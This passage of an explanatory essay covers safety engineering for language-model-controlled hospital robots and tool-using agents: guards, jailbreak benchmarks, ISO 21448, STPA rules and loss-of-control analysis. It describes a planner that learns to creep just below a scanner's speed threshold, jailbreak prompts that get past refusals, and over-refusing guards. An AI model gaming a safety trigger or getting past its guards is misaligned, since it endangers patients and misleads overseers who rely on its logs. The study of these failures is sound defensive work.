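Training the robot to refuse unsafe instructions worked much better. On the real arm, it cut completed unsafe tasks from 39.6% to 0.4% without reducing success on the safe ones. But this training needs examples of unsafe instructions, so somebody still has to decide which ones to include. In simulation, most of the remaining errors came from pairs of safe and unsafe tasks that looked nearly the same.

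Sometimes only the reason for a request makes it dangerous. A visitor might ask the robot to take water to the man in bed six so that his operation has to be cancelled. Karne and Balaji (2026), in *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes*, attached harmful reasons to five ordinary kitchen tasks in simulation and varied how openly the request stated the harm. One robot model completed about 95–97% of the tasks whether the reason was harmful or harmless.

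They also screened the requests with three guards built for chatbots. The guards flagged 92–98% of the requests that explicitly stated the harm, but at most 6% of those that only implied it. Human readers recognised the harm in 82% of the implied cases, so the text usually contained enough information. Raising the guards' sensitivity until they let through fewer than half of the implied cases made most of them also flag about 10% of harmless requests. The study covers one simulated kitchen and 51 reasons, so the percentages may not apply to a hospital.

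### A planner that learns its way around the trigger

A capable planner may also learn behaviour that avoids tripping the guard but defeats its purpose. On Omron's LD bases, the scanner's protective fields apply only above a certain speed, 300 mm/s on most models. A hospital might use such a base with a planner that learns from experience and is penalised for late deliveries.

A robot crossing a busy 20-metre corridor at 0.5 m/s needs 40 seconds, plus 75 seconds if the guard stops it five times for 15 seconds each. At 0.29 m/s, just below the threshold at which the protective fields switch on, it needs only 69 seconds, because the guard doesn't stop it and people step aside for a robot that keeps moving. The planner may therefore learn to creep through crowds just below the threshold because this earns a better score, which requires no concept of evading the guard.

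The guard would then log fewer stops, which the hospital could easily mistake for an improvement. The hospital had used this log to estimate how often the planner steers the robot at people, but that estimate is no longer valid once the planner has adapted to the trigger. A separate record of how close the robot passes to people, whatever its speed, would show the change.

### What a limit still guarantees

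Limits on speed, force and energy hold whatever the planner is trying to do. A base that weighs 200 kg with its load has a kinetic energy of

$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}mv^2$$

or 9 joules at 0.3 m/s and 441 joules at 2.1 m/s. If a circuit outside the planner's control keeps the base below 0.3 m/s, the planner can't produce the harder collision, whether it has misheard a nurse, learned a bad habit or followed a malicious request.

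The speed limit depends on an accurate speed measurement, so it fails if a wheel sensor reads zero while the robot slides across a wet floor. It also fails if the load is much heavier than the designers assumed.

The safe force limit also depends on what the robot is holding. A force of 67 newtons spread over a palm-sized area of 50 cm² may be no worse than a firm push. Through a scissor tip with an area of 1 mm², the same force produces 5,000 times the pressure. An engineer who set the limit for an empty gripper would have to set it again for scissors and for anything else people ask the robot to carry. Limits on motion also would not protect a person who swallows the wrong tablets after the robot brings them.

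### What ISO 21448 asks about the unknown

ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), is the car industry's standard for hazards that arise without a fault, and it explicitly allows for scenarios that nobody has thought of. It covers hazards caused by "functional insufficiencies", which are gaps in the specification of what the vehicle should do, or in the specification or performance of its electronic parts. A camera that works as built but doesn't recognise a pedestrian carrying a mattress could have such a gap.

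The standard divides scenarios into four areas, depending on whether they are known and whether they are safe. For the hospital robot, they might look like this:

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Carrying linen along an empty corridor | Cutting the power while a patient leans on the arm |
| Unknown | An unforeseen request that turns out to be harmless | An unforeseen request that hurts somebody |

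Engineers try to shrink both unsafe areas. According to the glossary of the software company itemis, they look for unknown unsafe scenarios through analysis, simulation and real-world trials. They then address those they find by improving the function, refining its specification or restricting its use.

According to ASAM's *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD*, the standard requires the manufacturer to show that the car behaves safely in known scenarios and that the likelihood of meeting unknown, unsafe ones is "sufficiently low". This is more realistic than demanding a complete hazard list, but it requires evidence about events that nobody has observed yet.

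Testing can provide some. Suppose the hospital robot gets through $n$ encounters without hurting anyone. If the true probability of harm per encounter were $p$, a clean record would have a probability of $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$n \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

The hospital needs about 30,000 encounters without harm, or 300 days at 100 a day, to show with 95% confidence that $p$ is below 10⁻⁴. At that rate, it would need about 820 years to confirm the 10⁻⁷ from the original fault tree.

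The calculation also assumes that future encounters will resemble the tested ones. This assumption is easier to defend for a car, whose job is always to drive somewhere, than for a robot that gets new kinds of jobs. An update to the planner weakens it further, so strictly speaking the count should start again.

The hospital can at least estimate how often new kinds of request arrive. Under the Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical method, the chance that the next request is of a new kind is roughly the share of past requests that were the only one of their kind. If 300 of 10,000 logged requests were one-offs, the chance is about 3%, or three new kinds a day at 100 requests a day. Most would be harmless, and the figure depends on how finely someone sorts the requests. But if it stays at 3% year after year, the range of requests the hospital hasn't seen isn't shrinking much.

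### Guards that check the plan

Several research groups have built guards that check a robot's plan for danger before the robot carries it out. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes an early one, RoboGuard, which sits beneath a planner based on a language model. Its designers gave it three general rules: respect privacy, don't physically harm anyone and avoid potentially hazardous areas. RoboGuard works out what these rules require in the current surroundings, so its designers don't need to list every hazard in advance.

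The robot keeps a map of the regions and objects it has detected. A second language model, which never receives the user's request, combines the map with the three rules and writes constraints in temporal logic, a formal notation for statements such as "never enter region 3". If $\phi^{(i)}$ is the constraint derived from rule $i$, the full condition is

$$\phi_{\text{safe}} = \phi^{(1)} \wedge \phi^{(2)} \wedge \phi^{(3)}$$

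An algorithm then checks whether the planner's proposed sequence of actions satisfies $\phi_{\text{safe}}$. If it does, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, RoboGuard substitutes a plan that satisfies $\phi_{\text{safe}}$.

Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the resulting plan always satisfies $\phi_{\text{safe}}$, whatever the planner proposed, but not that $\phi_{\text{safe}}$ covers every danger. In some tests, the second model had to recognise that a hammer can be a weapon as well as a tool, and the researchers give this as an example of the kind of meaning that led it to miss constraints.

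In simulation, prompts designed to get past the planner's own refusals led to unsafe plans in 92.3% of cases without RoboGuard and 2.3% with it. When attackers had full access to the guard's internal state, the rate with RoboGuard rose to 5.2%. The guard didn't block any of the safe tasks. It also stopped all 35 harmful behaviours the researchers tried to provoke in a real wheeled robot.

One real-world trial shows that RoboGuard depends on the map. The researchers told the robot to find a person and run into them. The map contained no people at first, so the guard imposed no constraint and let the robot explore. Once the mapping software had added a person, the guard blocked the approach. If the software never registers somebody, RoboGuard won't protect them, though a laser scanner on the base still might. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) points out that RoboGuard filters plans before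 execution and doesn't continuously supervise the robot as it carries them out.

RoboGuard's results were weaker on a different set of tasks. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, compared six guards in a simulated home, using 300 safe instructions and 300 unsafe ones that they had altered to get past safety checks. RoboGuard reduced the share of unsafe runs that ended in harm from 47.7% without a guard to 23.9%. The dangers included fire, electric shock and poisoning, whereas RoboGuard's original tests had mostly concerned where a wheeled robot went and what it looked for.

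RoboGuard intervened in only about 18% of the unsafe runs, yet the share that ended in harm fell by 24 percentage points, so its interventions can't explain the whole reduction. Wang and colleagues credit its ability to make the planner try again, but some of the difference may be due to chance or other effects of adding the guard.

The results for three of the other guards show why a guard should not be judged by harm rate alone. Llama Guard 3 Vision, a trained classifier, checks only the instruction text in this configuration. AgentSpec applies fixed rules to each action, and RoboSafe uses a language model to reason about each action.

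| Guard | Unsafe runs that ended in harm | Unsafe runs in which it intervened | Safe tasks it interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7% | – | – |
| AgentSpec | 35.6% | 19.5% | 3.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | 20.1% | 60.0% | 2.7% |
| RoboSafe | 5.8% | 92.8% | 91.0% |

RoboSafe interrupted safe tasks almost as often as unsafe ones, although it looks best in the first column. A guard that blocked 91% of all instructions at random would have left harm in about 4.3% of the unsafe runs (0.09 × 47.7%), slightly less than with RoboSafe. The robot completed only 11% of its safe tasks with RoboSafe, compared with 65% without a guard. In a hospital, many of the interruptions to safe tasks would count towards $G$, the harm the guard itself causes, and staff would probably switch the guard off within a day.

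Adding the camera image to the text made the classifiers intervene less often on both safe and unsafe instructions. Chen and colleagues found the same pattern with their judge. Images seem to make these models more lenient overall, which is disappointing for anyone who hoped a camera would let a guard recognise dangers that depend on meaning.

Guards are also limited by how long their checks take. RoboGuard's checks took 7.6 seconds per task and RoboSafe's 22.8. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, warns that a collision may happen while a monitor is still diagnosing the danger. At 0.5 m/s, the robot travels a metre during a two-second check. A slow guard can review a plan before the robot moves, but the scanner still has to respond when a visitor steps out of a doorway.

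Most of this evidence comes from simulations. *EMBGuard* (2026), which describes another of the six guards, acknowledges that its developers lacked the resources to test it on physical robots. The tests also consist largely of deliberately harmful instructions, so they provide less evidence about how guards handle a well-meaning nurse's request that has an unforeseen side effect.

### Systems methods for software agents

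Language models also control software agents, which act by calling tools such as calendars and email. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) proposes using STPA to find hazards in such an agent's work and turning the results into rules that a separate program enforces. Its example is an agent that resolves calendar conflicts and can list events, change them and send emails.

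In the example, a user's private medical appointment clashes with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and reveals what the appointment is for when it tells the colleagues about the change. Every tool worked correctly, so this is a component interaction accident.

The analysis starts with what each affected person values, such as privacy for the user and prompt notice for the colleagues. A violation of any of these values counts as a loss. The developers look for behaviour that could lead to a loss, write a requirement against it, and express that requirement as a rule about data or the order of tool calls. In this case, an email must not contain data that should be kept private from its recipient, and every attendee must get an email after each change to an event. The program that enforces the rules sorts actions into those it blocks, those it requires, those it allows and those the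 user has to confirm.

The rules can conflict, much as the hospital robot sometimes does harm whether it stops or not. Doshi and colleagues mention a cautious option that blocks all emails once the agent has listed the calendar's events. But the agent has to list the events to find a scheduling conflict, and it has to send emails after changing an event. Under both rules, it would have to leave the scheduling conflict alone or break a rule. Doshi and colleagues also suggest hiding the unrelated events from the agent before it writes the email, which avoids this problem.

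The rules rely on labels that mark data as private or public. Labels can let a guard check for a danger that depends on what something means. In the hospital, barcodes on the tablets and the patient's wristband would let a simple device refuse a wrong delivery. But somebody has to label everything correctly, and the device can't detect that the pharmacist put the wrong tablets in the bag.

Doshi and colleagues tested the idea only in a formal model, using a tool that searches every sequence of steps up to a set length. The tool quickly found a leak without the rules and found none with them, and the rules still allowed harmless sequences. They had not yet built the program that would enforce the rules, so the result shows only that the rules are consistent in the model, not how well they would work with a real agent.

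In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) studied a larger system, an AI company that lets a coding agent change its own software. They define loss of control as a state in which people can no longer reliably constrain, check, reverse or halt the agent's changes in time to prevent serious harm. They reconstructed a generic company from public documents and applied three methods to it.

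STECA looks for gaps in an early description of a system. Its use here showed that the public documents do not specify who is responsible for several safety tasks, including who has the authority to pause or restrict the agent. The STPA analysis identified a late stop command as an unsafe control action. A stop command can be late, for instance, because a warning is waiting in a queue or a decision needs several approvals. If monitoring lags by 30 minutes and the agent makes a change every 20 seconds, it makes 90 changes before anyone can react.

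The third method, FRAM, analyses how ordinary variations combine. Carlucci and colleagues describe how a company might gradually grant more exceptions, remove alarms that never seem to detect anything and keep the same number of reviewers as the agent's output grows. Each decision is reasonable, but together they weaken all the safeguards at once. A new model can have the same effect immediately if the company designed its monitoring for the old one.

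These weaknesses are possible, but the study doesn't show that they exist at any company. Carlucci and colleagues had no internal data and chose not to rank the dangers. They considered FMEA, fault trees and HAZOP unsuitable and didn't use them, so their results don't show that those methods would have missed the same problems. FRAM is also limited because it assumes that nobody is deliberately working against the controls.

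An assumption behind the controls can also be false from the start. Suppose a company tests several agents that it believes are isolated from one another, but the agents can exchange messages. Any safeguard that treats each agent as acting alone then has a wrong process model.

### Designs that rely less on a hazard list

Engineers can reduce their dependence on a list of dangers, but every alternative they have requires a list of something else:

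| Design | What engineers still have to list | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Permit only known-safe actions | Safe actions and the conditions that make them safe | The robot refuses many harmless requests |
| Restrict where and for what the robot runs | Permitted places, users and tasks | The robot is less useful |
| Remove energy or dangerous materials | Sources of energy and harmful contents | The robot can't do jobs that need them |
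| Monitor the assumptions | Assumptions and signs that they no longer hold | Staff have to follow up the warnings |
| Revise the list after incidents | Incidents and near misses | Somebody may be hurt first |

#### Permitting only known-safe actions

A hazard missing from a hazard list can leave a patient unprotected, whereas an action missing from a list of permitted actions usually only makes the robot refuse a request. This is an advantage of listing permitted actions, although a refusal can also do harm, for example if the request was for insulin.

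*Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026) describes filters that reject any plan taking the robot outside a set of states engineers have calculated to be safe. These filters work best for positions and speeds. An action such as "hand over the object" is harder to approve because it is safe with a toy but dangerous with a knife.

Individually safe actions can also be dangerous in combination. For example, an agent allowed to read private files and publish public ones might publish what it has read. Forty approved actions make 1,600 ordered pairs and 64,000 ordered triples, so engineers must either check many combinations or, as Doshi and colleagues tried to do, find rules that cover them all.

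#### Restricting where and for what the robot runs

A robot that only carries linen at night needs a much smaller context table. With five relevant variables instead of 13, the number of contexts falls from about 1.6 million to 243. Doshi and colleagues make a related argument for agents with narrow tasks, because developers of general-purpose agents struggle to state precise safety requirements.

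The robot, or somebody watching it, has to detect when it has left its permitted conditions. If a confused patient walks into the corridor at night, the restriction to empty corridors no longer protects anyone by itself. Restrictions also tend to loosen, because each extra task looks like a small step and saves somebody work. In the documents that Carlucci and colleagues studied, a named role could expand the use of an AI system, but no matching role could reduce it. A hospital should name someone who can take tasks away from the robot.

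#### Removing energy or dangerous materials

This option depends least on predicting the planner's behaviour. If the robot never carries hot tea, no misunderstanding can make it spill any. If its arm is too weak to crush a hand, it hardly matters why the planner closes the gripper.

However, a weak arm may be unable to hold up a patient who leans on it while getting out of his chair, in which case removing one hazard has made another worse. The hospital also has to know which materials are dangerous and to whom, since a peanut biscuit is harmless to most patients but could kill one with an allergy. And if the robot no longer carries tea, a nurse has to, and she may spill it too.

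#### Monitoring the assumptions

Leveson proposes deriving warning signs from the assumptions a design depends on. These "assumption-based leading indicators" are meant to show that risk is growing before an accident happens. At Moerdijk, a check for changes in the catalyst's composition could have warned the company that nobody had tested the new catalyst with the liquid used to warm the reactor. Chemical companies often monitor leaks instead, but Leveson argues that leaks would not have revealed the growing risk in the major process accidents of recent decades.

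For the hospital robot, the list might begin like this:

| Assumption | Sign that it no longer holds |
|---|---|
| Patients don't lean on the arm | Sideways force on the arm while the base is stationary |
| Staff can quickly clear a stopped robot | Time from stop to reset is increasing |
| The planner keeps its distance from people | Closer passes at speeds just below the scanner's threshold |
| New requests resemble the tested ones | A growing share of requests of a new kind |

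The first sign would be particularly useful, because a hospital that noticed patients leaning on the robot could fit locking joints or move it away from chairs before a stop caused a fall. Carlucci and colleagues suggest similar indicators for AI companies, including the time from an alert to an intervention and the number and age of exceptions to the rules.

An indicator can't cover an assumption that nobody has written down, and people rarely monitor for something they consider impossible. The staff at Moerdijk, for example, considered a runaway reaction impossible. Recording assumptions during the hazard analysis makes such gaps less likely, because other people can question a written assumption such as "standing still is harmless".

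#### Revising the list after incidents

Even a careful analysis misses problems that are found only once the system is operating. Leveson describes a HAZOP of a fertiliser plant in which an experienced team made 436 recommendations but missed a requirement to shut off a gas supply valve in certain conditions. That omission contributed to a hydrogen fire after the plant started up.

How quickly incidents fill such gaps depends on how many machines are in use. If an unlisted hazard causes an incident at an average rate of $\lambda$ per robot per year, the probability that it hasn't yet appeared after $T$ years with $k$ robots is

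$$e^{-\lambda k T}$$

If the rate is one incident per robot every 50 years, a hospital with one robot has a 90% chance of not seeing the hazard in five years. A manufacturer with 200 robots has only a 2% chance of not seeing it in one year, provided that every hospital reports its incidents. Pooling reports, including near misses, is therefore much more effective than having each hospital revise its own list.

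The calculation assumes a constant rate. If the manufacturer replaces the planner every few months, some of the old incidents may no longer be possible, while new ones have had little time to appear. An entry about a dangerous state, such as a patient losing his support when the power goes off, is likely to remain useful after an update, but an entry about why the old planner approached him may not.
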